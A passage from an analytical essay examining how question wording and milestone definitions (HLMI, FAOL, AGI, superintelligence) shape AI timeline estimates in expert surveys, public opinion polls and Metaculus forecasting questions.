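The preprint's other explanation is that people read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. "Full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy, and AI Impacts suggested this reading after listening to test respondents talk through the questions. It would also explain a delay of decades, since businesses are often slow to adopt new technology. If some people followed the instruction and others ignored it, the answers might split into two clusters, as they did, but the split has other possible causes, including the two ways of asking about dates. However, the FAOL group expected truck driving to become automatable in little more than a decade, which seems early for anyone imagining an economy with no human truck drivers.

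The questions that came before FAOL are a more promising explanation. Respondents had to estimate when the four jobs would become automatable, then name a job that would be among the last and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just answered 2120 for mathematicians can hardly answer 2050 for all occupations. The HLMI group did not answer these earlier questions. Estimates for the last job and for FAOL also move together. Between 2022 and 2023, among people who gave a number of years, estimates for the last job moved about 32 years earlier and estimates for FAOL about 38, compared with 12 for HLMI.

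However, part of the gap already appears in the answers about single jobs. Respondents expected machines to be able to do "every task" by 2047, but they gave later dates for the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher. Perhaps "task" suggests something narrow with a clear end, such as translating a page or folding a shirt, while a job includes deciding what needs doing. Respondents also gave 2050 for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, one of 39 specific tasks in the survey. So the people who dated "every task" probably weren't thinking of the hardest tasks. They could reply that no ordinary worker solves such problems on demand, so a machine could beat human workers without solving them.

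The most likely explanation is that "every task" brings easy examples to mind, while the FAOL questions make people think about hard ones. If so, most of the gap would be a wording effect, but we still wouldn't know which date to believe. The FAOL group may have given the more considered answer, because they had thought about difficult cases first. However, Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. At the same rate of progress, the median area would get there in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, although one area of research reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than automating every job.

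### An experiment that could settle it

AI Impacts could separate most of these explanations by varying three things independently. Half of the respondents would read about tasks and half about occupations, half would get the questions about particular jobs first, and half would get the clause about disruption. With the 2,488 people who gave usable answers in 2023, each of the eight groups would have about 310 people. If people who read "every task" after thinking about the last job to be automated also gave dates near 2116, the earlier questions would be the cause. If they still answered 2047, the word "occupation" would be a more likely cause.

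Surveyors could test for misreading with a follow-up question that asks respondents whether their date would change if no employer ever bought the machines. Anyone who says yes has answered a question about adoption. Surveyors could use a similar question to check whether respondents had physical work in mind.

Even then, we would know only what changes the answers. To find out what researchers believe, AI Impacts would have to ask the same people for both dates, point out that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, and see which date they changed. If most of them moved FAOL to the 2040s, then the 2116 date was a product of the question. If they moved HLMI later instead, then the product of the question was the widely reported 2047 date. They might also keep both dates and explain why a machine that can do every task still can't do every job.

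We may not learn this from the unpublished 2024 survey, because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, which is sensible for measuring trends. The forecast dates for both milestones moved significantly earlier between 2022 and 2023. We can trust the direction of that change more than either date, because the wording was the same in both years.

### Smaller wording effects

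The HLMI answers also depend on whether people are asked for a time or a probability. Those who gave the number of years until a 50 percent chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, in 2040. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away, in 2057. Everyone read the same definition, so the 17-year gap is purely a wording effect, and it is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still real, because even 34 years is less than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years.

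The same thing happens with forecasts about retail salespeople. When people were asked for the chance that machines could replace them by 2043, the median answer was 50 percent. When people were asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent chose 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, and they give both equal weight.

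Wording has a smaller effect on questions about catastrophe, but the answers break a rule of probability. One random group gave a median 5 percent chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another gave a median 10 percent chance that this happens through human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so a catastrophe caused that way can't be more likely than one from any AI-related cause. The 2022 survey found the same medians. Naming a cause may raise estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

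The doubling from 5 to 10 percent exaggerates the difference, however. People like round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent for the broad question and 51 percent for the narrow one. A third group, which considered the broad outcome within the next 100 years, also had a median of 5 percent. A reader who wants to know whether AI researchers take the risk seriously gets much the same answer from all three wordings. (An experiment with members of the public, who saw example odds before answering, found a vastly larger effect.)

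Some changes of wording had no detectable effect. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority. Half of the respondents read a definition whose examples included work on biased AI systems, and the other half read one without that example. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable, though the example might have been expected to persuade people who care about discrimination and doubt the risk of extinction. About 70 percent of all respondents wanted safety research to have more priority.

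### Three answers about an intelligence explosion

The researchers also answered three kinds of question about what happens once HLMI exists, with roughly 300 people answering each.

| What respondents judged | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% |
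| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI | 60% |

A journalist could use real figures from this table to report that experts think an intelligence explosion has about a 50%, 20% or 10% chance of happening. The medians have hardly changed since 2016.

Unlike the dates for HLMI and FAOL, these answers don't contradict one another. According to the argument in the first question, if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A person can find that plausible and still doubt that it would happen within two years of HLMI. The last two rows concern how capable AI becomes, not how fast technology advances. Technology might advance quickly because millions of machines, each only slightly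 better than a human expert, are doing research at once.

The 10 percent figure, an estimate of takeoff speed, is the survey's closest thing to a forecast of the step from AGI to superintelligence. Treating 2047 as the experts' date for superintelligence assumes that this step takes no time, but the median respondent gave it only a 10 percent chance of taking two years or less.

### How the results get retold

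The term "HLMI" predates these surveys, and its earlier definition was easier to meet. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. They coined the term to avoid familiar ones such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which might associate the poll with a particular camp. Their HLMI "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

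Müller and Bostrom reported a median date of 2040 for their version, 21 years earlier than the 2061 of the 2016 survey. This gap is almost no evidence of how expert opinion changed in the roughly three years between the surveys, because the later respondents were dating a much harder milestone and were also different people.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues mixes up the two definitions of HLMI. Its summary correctly describes HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task. A later chapter says that researchers' median estimates differed by more than 69 years when they considered FAOL instead of HLMI, but it gives Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. That definition makes the gap look reasonable, because doing most jobs as well as a typical person is far easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply. The definitions that actually produced the gap are nearly equivalent,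 which makes the result strange, but a reader would not learn this from the report.

The report's other error is describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment. The 2116 date, like the 2047 one, is a forecast of what machines will be able to do. No respondent forecast how long adoption would take, and actual automation could come later than 2116 or never happen. A labor ministry relying on the report's description might conclude that machines will be capable of all work in 2047 and that the economy will finish adopting them in 2116, which would seem to give it nearly 70 years to adjust.

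Language models drafted most of the report's text, and Sarma and colleagues say they had to correct drafts that sometimes "conflated distinct concepts". We can't tell whether a model or a person introduced these two errors. Neither error affects the report's main finding about dates, that forecasts made by several methods have moved earlier.

Changing a milestone's name can also cause confusion. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presents a forecast about machines that beat human workers at everything as one about machines that merely equal them. AI Impacts encouraged this by using "human-level performance" for both milestones in its summary. In a discussion of another forecasting survey, Epoch AI sorts participants by whether they expect "HLMI" by 2030, then uses Eli Lifland's "AGI timeline" of about 2031 to place him outside that group.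 This is harmless if the two terms have the same definition there, but a reader who knows HLMI from the AI Impacts surveys would expect it to mean something harder to achieve than most versions of AGI.

The most common distortion is to leave out one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most readers of this literature will see the HLMI date of 2047 and not the FAOL date of 2116.

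### Combining the two dates

Adamczewski proposes a single headline estimate to prevent this kind of selection. It treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and weights them equally. It also uses curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, and takes the median of those curves, whereas Grace and colleagues took the mean. This gives a 20 percent chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Combining the two questions moves the headline median 26 years later than the usual 2047, while the new curves hardly change the results.

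One objection is that nobody gave a forecast for this combined milestone. If most of the FAOL group misread their question, then the 2073 figure combines valid forecasts with mistaken ones. Adamczewski, who is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, replies that AI Impacts already merges the people who gave years with the people who gave probabilities, even though their answers differ by a factor of two. That is a fair point about consistency, but those respondents all read the same definition, whereas respondents may see HLMI and FAOL as different milestones.

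Adamczewski also recommends showing how widely researchers disagree rather than reporting only a median, whether or not answers are combined. Even in the combined estimate, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1 percent to a 60 percent chance of full automation by 2048. An official who saw only the 2073 median would not know that a quarter of the researchers thought full automation would probably be possible within 25 years of the survey.

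## Do opinion polls change with the term used?

Nobody seems to have published a polling experiment comparing "AGI" with "superintelligence" in otherwise identical questions about the future of AI. Most other wording changes that researchers have tested made little difference. The exception was a change in how people gave their answers, which shifted a median answer by a factor of 750,000.

### Polls that used several terms

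In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which tracks American attitudes to AI, asked US adults how soon three kinds of AI would exist, without defining them. The median answers were 2 years for AGI, 5 years for human-level AI and 5 years for superintelligence.

The median dates for human-level AI and superintelligence could match because people expect an extremely fast takeoff, because they treat the two terms as synonyms, or because those with no firm view picked a round number. We can't determine which from the medians, and matching medians don't show that any one person gave the same answer for both terms. The earlier date for AGI is just as hard to interpret, because many definitions of AGI describe roughly human-level AI. Perhaps "general" made people think of a chatbot that will discuss any topic, which they already had in 2023.

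The Sentience Institute notes that the public gives earlier dates than experts do, but warns that its respondents supplied their own meanings. This undermines the comparison, because the AI researchers who gave 2047 in the same year were forecasting a defined milestone, HLMI, and we don't know what the public was forecasting. When both groups forecast the same quantity, the order can reverse. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experts expect generative AI to assist with a much larger share of American work hours by 2030 than the public does.

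Two years later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, polled 2,000 US adults and briefly described its terms to them. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49 percent expected "superhuman" AI within five. These may not be the same people, since someone who expects expert-level AI next year and superhuman AI in 2060 belongs only to the first group. The figures therefore don't show how long anyone expects the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take.

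They do imply medians of just over two years and just over five, almost the same as the Sentience Institute's medians for AGI and superintelligence. But "two years" meant 2025 in the first poll and 2027 in the second. The polls used different terms and respondents, so this is weak evidence, but many people seem to have meant "soon" and "a bit later" without having a date in mind.

Describing AI as superhuman rather than expert-level changed answers about policy less than one might expect. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 57 percent thought developers should either never build expert-level AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the figure was 64 percent. People apparently noticed the difference, but a majority wanted restraint in both cases.

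That seven-point gap gives a rough idea of how much a journalist can mislead readers by swapping the terms. The magazine PC Gamer, for example, described an AI Policy Institute question about superintelligence as a question about AGI. A reader would conclude that Americans had given their opinion of a much less powerful machine. If opinion about the two differs by only seven points, the swap misstates the level of opposition but doesn't turn a minority into a majority.

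Pollsters sometimes merge AGI and superintelligence in one question. The Sentience Institute found that 63 percent supported a ban on "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". A campaigner could cite this as opposition to either. The words "artificial general intelligence" may not have mattered much, because 64 percent also supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI "smarter than humans", and that question didn't mention AGI.

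### Swapping words at random

The best-known test of wording concerned the pause proposed in the open letter. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those adults, 69 percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov then tested whether this introduction had increased support by randomly giving 1,000 US citizens one of three versions.

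| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' warning | 61% | 19% |
| Warning and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with about 333 people in each group, the test would usually miss a real difference of less than about ten points. The second version repeated the original wording and got 61 percent support, eight points lower than in the first poll. The first poll came soon after the letter, when the warning was in the news, and respondents to the second poll answered a question about human extinction before the one about a pause.

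Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral version later that month, with "some" technology leaders in favour and others against. Support fell to 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed. More Americans favoured a pause than opposed one in every version, but only some versions found support from two thirds of them.

Whether a question asks about support or opposition can matter more than the term it uses. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 percent opposed it when the question asked about opposition. These figures add up to 108 percent, so even if nobody was undecided, at least eight points must come from how the question was asked. This may be because some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

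The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran two experiments on terms in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. In one, people were asked whether they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. The choice of term made no statistically significant difference. However, 82 percent agreed overall, so a more alarming term could not have raised agreement much.

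In the other experiment, people saw "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and chose which of ten applications used it. This time the term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, but not for social robots. So people can agree that several technologies need careful management while having different ideas of what each one is.

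Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) confuse these two results in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of AI polling. They report that it made little difference whether people were asked which applications use "AI" or which use "robots". But the experiment on applications found large differences, and the one that found no difference was about careful management. The researchers take the reported similarity as a sign that the words point to overlapping concepts in people's minds, but the experiment on applications gives good reason to doubt that.

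The 2018 survey also asked the same people whether they supported developing AI and whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence. Average support on a five-point scale was slightly favourable for AI and 0.24 points lower, almost exactly neutral, for high-level machine intelligence. The two questions were about different things, so the gap isn't strictly a wording effect. It suggests that people are somewhat warier of a more capable machine, as they were in the Future of Life Institute's poll.

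Critics of AI companies often worry about the habit of describing software as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this language changes opinions. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the reading packets used human-like language. For example, one referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

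The analysis covered 815 people and 13 measures of opinion, including who is to blame for harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI will replace doctors. Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. Across both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

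After reading a fifth packet, of articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, 97 participants were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. Even this packet had little effect on whether they blamed users or developers, or on whether they expected AI to replace human work.

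Hou and colleagues suggest that substance matters more than style, though they tested only a single reading session and their participants came from an online panel that doesn't represent the whole population. Their result can't settle the question about "AGI" and "superintelligence", because those terms are supposed to name different programs, whereas "thinks" and "processes" can describe the same one. Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" may therefore change the substance too.

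A comparison between two 2023 polls shows why random assignment is useful. Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had found only 9 percent. Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" may explain some of the gap, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between good and harm. In Monmouth's poll, 46 percent chose equal amounts of both, and some of them would probably have leaned towards good if given the option. Hou and colleagues' results are a further reason not to attribute the whole gap to Monmouth's description.

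### A chance of 5 percent, or 1 in 15 million

The largest effect comes from a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humans would be extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

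Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, gave a median of 1 percent. The first figure is five times that, and the second is 150,000 times lower. A newspaper could report either that the public is more worried about extinction than the best forecasters or that it is hardly worried at all. Karger and colleagues changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

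*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about a later project, cites this result as proof that the wording of a question can bias answers enormously. One of the criticised report's authors replied that this conflates two problems. The author accepted that wording always matters to some extent, but said this case is mainly about the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities.

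The reply is largely right. People who think extinction is very unlikely may write "1 percent" or "5 percent" because hardly anyone thinks in numbers like 0.00001 percent. Asking whether people support a ban doesn't raise this problem, so the result doesn't suggest that replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" would have a huge effect. But it does give us reason to distrust any report that the public sees "a 5 percent chance" of extinction. The lower figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believe either, since examples of rare events may have pulled respondents' answers down.

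In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said they were surprised by the size of the effect. They thought the experts and superforecasters in the study were less susceptible to it, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but neither group took the follow-up survey.

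Pollsters can avoid tiny numbers by asking how concerned or how sure people are, and some of these answers are quite stable. In YouGov's first poll, 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and the share was the same in its second poll, which asked different questions beforehand. Yet only 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, while 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Naming a cause seems to raise concern, as it raised the probabilities that AI researchers gave.

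Adding a date may have the opposite effect. YouGov's second poll asked about AI without a time limit, and 44 percent of respondents thought it was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities found that 22 percent considered this at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within 10. The response scales differ, but someone who expects AI to end humanity in the year 3000 could, without contradiction, call it likely in YouGov's poll and unlikely in Rethink Priorities' poll.

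### Asking about something specific

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares surveys of its own staff and of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. People can argue about what counts as "Nobel-level", but both groups were judging a recognisable achievement by the same date, so the gap is much better evidence of a real disagreement than a gap between two dates for "AGI" would be.

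YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens in the spring to compare AI with professionals at particular activities. Only 26 percent thought AI was already better at scientific research, and 28 percent thought it would be better in ten years. For translation, the share fell from 47 percent now to 45 percent in ten years. These answers are hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's finding that about half of US adults expect superhuman AI by 2030. Either the two samples differed greatly or many people who expect "superhuman AI" don't picture a machine that does science better than scientists.

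More people also expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (39 percent) than expect AI to outdo professional researchers by 2036 (28 percent). These views could be consistent, because AI abilities are uneven. A system might make one great discovery and still be worse than a professional at most of the job.

Even plain "AI" means different things to different people. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to find out what they had been thinking about. Among people who considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62 percent said yes and 10 percent said no. Among the 36 percent who also considered society, 31 percent said yes and 39 percent said no. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who already disliked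 AI may have been more likely to mention job losses. But the interviews do show that one percentage can combine answers from people who were considering different effects of AI.

### The missing experiment

Polls from the autumn of 2026 are easy to misread without a direct test of whether the term used changes the answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People may want to stop superintelligence and only slow other AI, or the word itself may sound more threatening. Comparing polls from different years won't show which explanation is right, because opinion is changing too. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that 49 percent thought AI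 was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that an AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64 percent in October 2026.

An experiment would have to vary the term and its description separately. Four groups would each read one term, "AGI" or "superintelligence", with one of two descriptions, either AI as good as a typical professional at most tasks or AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Two more groups would each read one of the terms with no description, as in most headlines. All six groups would then answer the same questions about a ban and about when such AI will arrive.

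If answers depended on the description and not the term, pollsters could use any term as long as they defined it. If people who read "superintelligence" were more hostile even when it was defined as AI at the level of a typical professional, the word itself would be affecting their answers. The two groups given no description would show which meaning people assume, and a final question could ask what they had pictured.

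The experiment would need about 1,500 people per group, or 9,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups. More than twice that many people answered YouGov's first question about a pause.

Pollsters could test Sinha's claim about Trump's term "Super Intelligence" by asking two further groups the same question about existing products, using "artificial intelligence" with one group and "Super Intelligence" with the other. They should probably do this soon, while the new name is still unfamiliar. In late November, EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reported that Americans in all 50 states still searched Google more often for "artificial intelligence". If the new name catches on, voters who tell a pollster that they oppose "superintelligence" might mean the chatbots on their phones,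 which are not the main target of the bills to ban superintelligence.

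## What do forecasting questions about AGI really ask?

Unlike some pollsters, forecasting sites must define "AGI", because somebody eventually has to decide which forecasters were right. Each question comes with *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for settling it. Forecasters are supposed to predict when those conditions will hold, but most other people see only the headline.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, each with nearly 2,000 forecasters. In October 2026, the median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. Writers have cited such medians as dates for AGI without giving the criteria, which include playing a 1980s video game and assembling a model Ferrari.

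### What a system has to do

*When will the first general AI system be devised* is a market on the same event at another forecasting site, Manifold. It reproduces the criteria for "general" AI, which the table lists beside those for "weakly general" AI.

| Question | Area | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize |
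| | Language | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to |
| | School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| | Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play |
| General | Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
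| | Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions |
| | Knowledge | Average 90% on an exam in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| | Coding | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark with the first answer |

A single "unified" system has to do everything on the question's list. According to the text in Matuschak's notes, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. This rules out separate specialised programs behind one interface.

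### The video game that holds up "weak AGI"

In February 2026, Mollick counted three of the four items for weakly general AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd item, GPT-4 the SAT item and GPT-4.5 the Turing test item, leaving only the game item unmet.

A strict judge might not accept all three. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that judges in a March 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did actual humans. But Metaculus administrators have said that the Loebner item requires an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The prize can't settle the matter, because its organisers held the last contest in 2019, without judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* ranks this as the hardest of the four items because only this one has an opponent trying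 to make the machine fail. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous".

The SAT item has a different problem. AI that has solved a famous problem about fluid flow can obviously do school mathematics, but a current model could still fail this item because of its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it. *Long list of AI questions* warns that OpenAI may not have kept test questions out of GPT-4's training data.

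In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects keys and avoids traps, but earns points so rarely that learning programs long struggled with the game. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o could infer from the screen that the player needed the key, but consistently failed to carry out the moves to get it.

AI has since finished much longer games, though never quite in the way the question demands:

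- GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the game stayed paused while the model thought, and that the model received the player's position as well as screenshots.
- Astra also won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. As Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, explains, it played through a text terminal with software it had written for itself.
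- Four Gemini agents defeated the final dragon in Minecraft after 27 hours and 605 deaths. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, describe how the agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players through a software library.

Given these results, at least one current model could probably learn *Montezuma's Revenge* with some help from its set-up. But the criteria specify visual input and standard controls, and somebody has to run the test. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57 appeared. The question stayed open because it requires a unified system, and neither program could do the other's work.

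In October, forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September 2026, even though those dates had already passed. Some of this probability may come from old forecasts that nobody updated, and some from people who think a qualifying system already exists and expect Metaculus to recognise it later.

### A model car and an exam nobody reports

The items for "general" AI are harder to judge. One is a two-hour Turing test, which gives an informed judge plenty of time to probe for weaknesses, and developers train their chatbots to admit that they are AI. In October 2025, the median forecast on a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029.

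The robotics item allows a system "appropriate actuators", so it tests whether software can control suitable hardware. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026) gave several language models control of a robotic arm, a real four-legged robot and simulated bodies to test whether a model can understand a scene and issue commands that reliably change it. Assembling a model car requires much more than that, including handling small parts in the right order.

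The knowledge and coding items should be the easiest for today's models, but recent scores on either test are hard to find, perhaps because developers prefer to report harder tests. A system that always gave the right answer would still fail the knowledge item if more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, because it would score below 75 percent in that subject.

The question can be settled without anyone running all four tests. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the criteria is enough, as is a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. OpenAI could therefore make the "general AI" question resolve sooner by credibly stating that its system can meet the criteria. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" did not qualify, because he said nothing about these tests.

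### Superintelligence before general AI?

A third Metaculus question, on the time between weak AGI and superintelligence, has a median of 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for "general" AI. Taken at face value, these medians mean that forecasters expect superintelligence before "general" AI.

The sum is misleading, however, because medians don't add. Suppose a builder thinks a permit will take 1, 2 or 12 weeks, each equally likely, and thinks the same about the building work. Each median is 2 weeks, which suggests 4 weeks in all. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 weeks, so the median total is 13 weeks. A long delay at either stage is enough to make the whole project late.

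The Metaculus forecasts have the same shape. Forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence would be more than 117 months, over four times the median gap. Unless the gap is usually very short when weak AGI arrives late, the median date for superintelligence is probably later than January 2030 and could be later than November 2030.

The three questions also drew different forecasters. Only 357 people answered the one about superintelligence, and they may expect faster progress than the much larger groups who answered the other two. Metaculus could test this by asking the same people for all three dates.

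Even a real difference in the dates might not be a contradiction. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence far exceeds people in virtually all domains, so it should be able to put together a model car. But if the criteria covered only intellectual work, AI could surpass every scientist while robots still struggled with small parts. The headline doesn't define superintelligence, so a reader who sees only "28.1 months" can't tell whether the order is impossible or just surprising.

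### Five years after which AGI?

Metaculus also has questions that begin "Five years after AGI". The median forecasts in October included world economic growth of 7.4 percent a year, employment of 39.7 percent of the US population (about 60 percent now) and a 1 percent chance that humans are extinct.

These headlines don't specify which kind of AGI begins the five-year period. Based on the median forecasts, the period would end in September 2032 for weakly general AI and in November 2035 for general AI. A fall in employment from 60 percent to 40 within five years would be astonishingly fast if the period began when a chatbot finished an old video game, but easier to understand if it began when a robot could follow assembly instructions.

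Combining these forecasts with the 28.1 months may not describe anyone's view, since only 35 people answered the growth question. A reader who counts from weak AGI might still combine them, and Metaculus forecasters would then seem to expect superintelligence less than halfway through the period, yet an economy growing only two or three times as fast as today's. That would be a remarkable view, because Christiano's test for even a *slow* takeoff involves growth of about 19 percent a year.

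The scoring system also makes the extinction forecast, from 168 people, less reliable. Metaculus awards points for accuracy, but nobody would be left to award them for correctly predicting extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about points should answer zero.

### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

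The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen this century, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047.

The institute's heading says that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which drops the condition. A conditional forecast ignores the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't come this century. To include it, multiply each conditional figure by 0.8:

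| By | If AGI comes this century | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of the century | 100% | 80% |

So experts gave AGI about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The unconditional probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This is approximate because it multiplies group medians, and respondents may have paired their answers in different ways.

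Dropping the condition therefore makes the date about seven years too early. That error is fairly small given that the middle half of the conditional forecast runs from 2039 to 2065, but it grows quickly as the chance of AGI falls. If experts had given AGI a 60 percent chance this century, the overall probability would have reached 50 percent only when the conditional probability reached 83 percent, which would be after 2065. If they had given it less than a 50 percent chance, there would be no median date this century.

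The gap between this panel and Metaculus is much larger, about 27 years. Neither definition is strictly harder than the other. The panel's AGI, unlike Metaculus's, needs no robot, but it has to beat excellent lawyers, accountants and engineers at nearly all their desk work. The Metaculus system could pass a law exam without being able to handle a case. Much of the gap may come from the difference in definitions, though the two groups of forecasters probably also disagree about AI.

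The panel may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This gives us reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, although accuracy over 18 months doesn't tell us much about accuracy out to 2050.

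### When a share of votes became a probability

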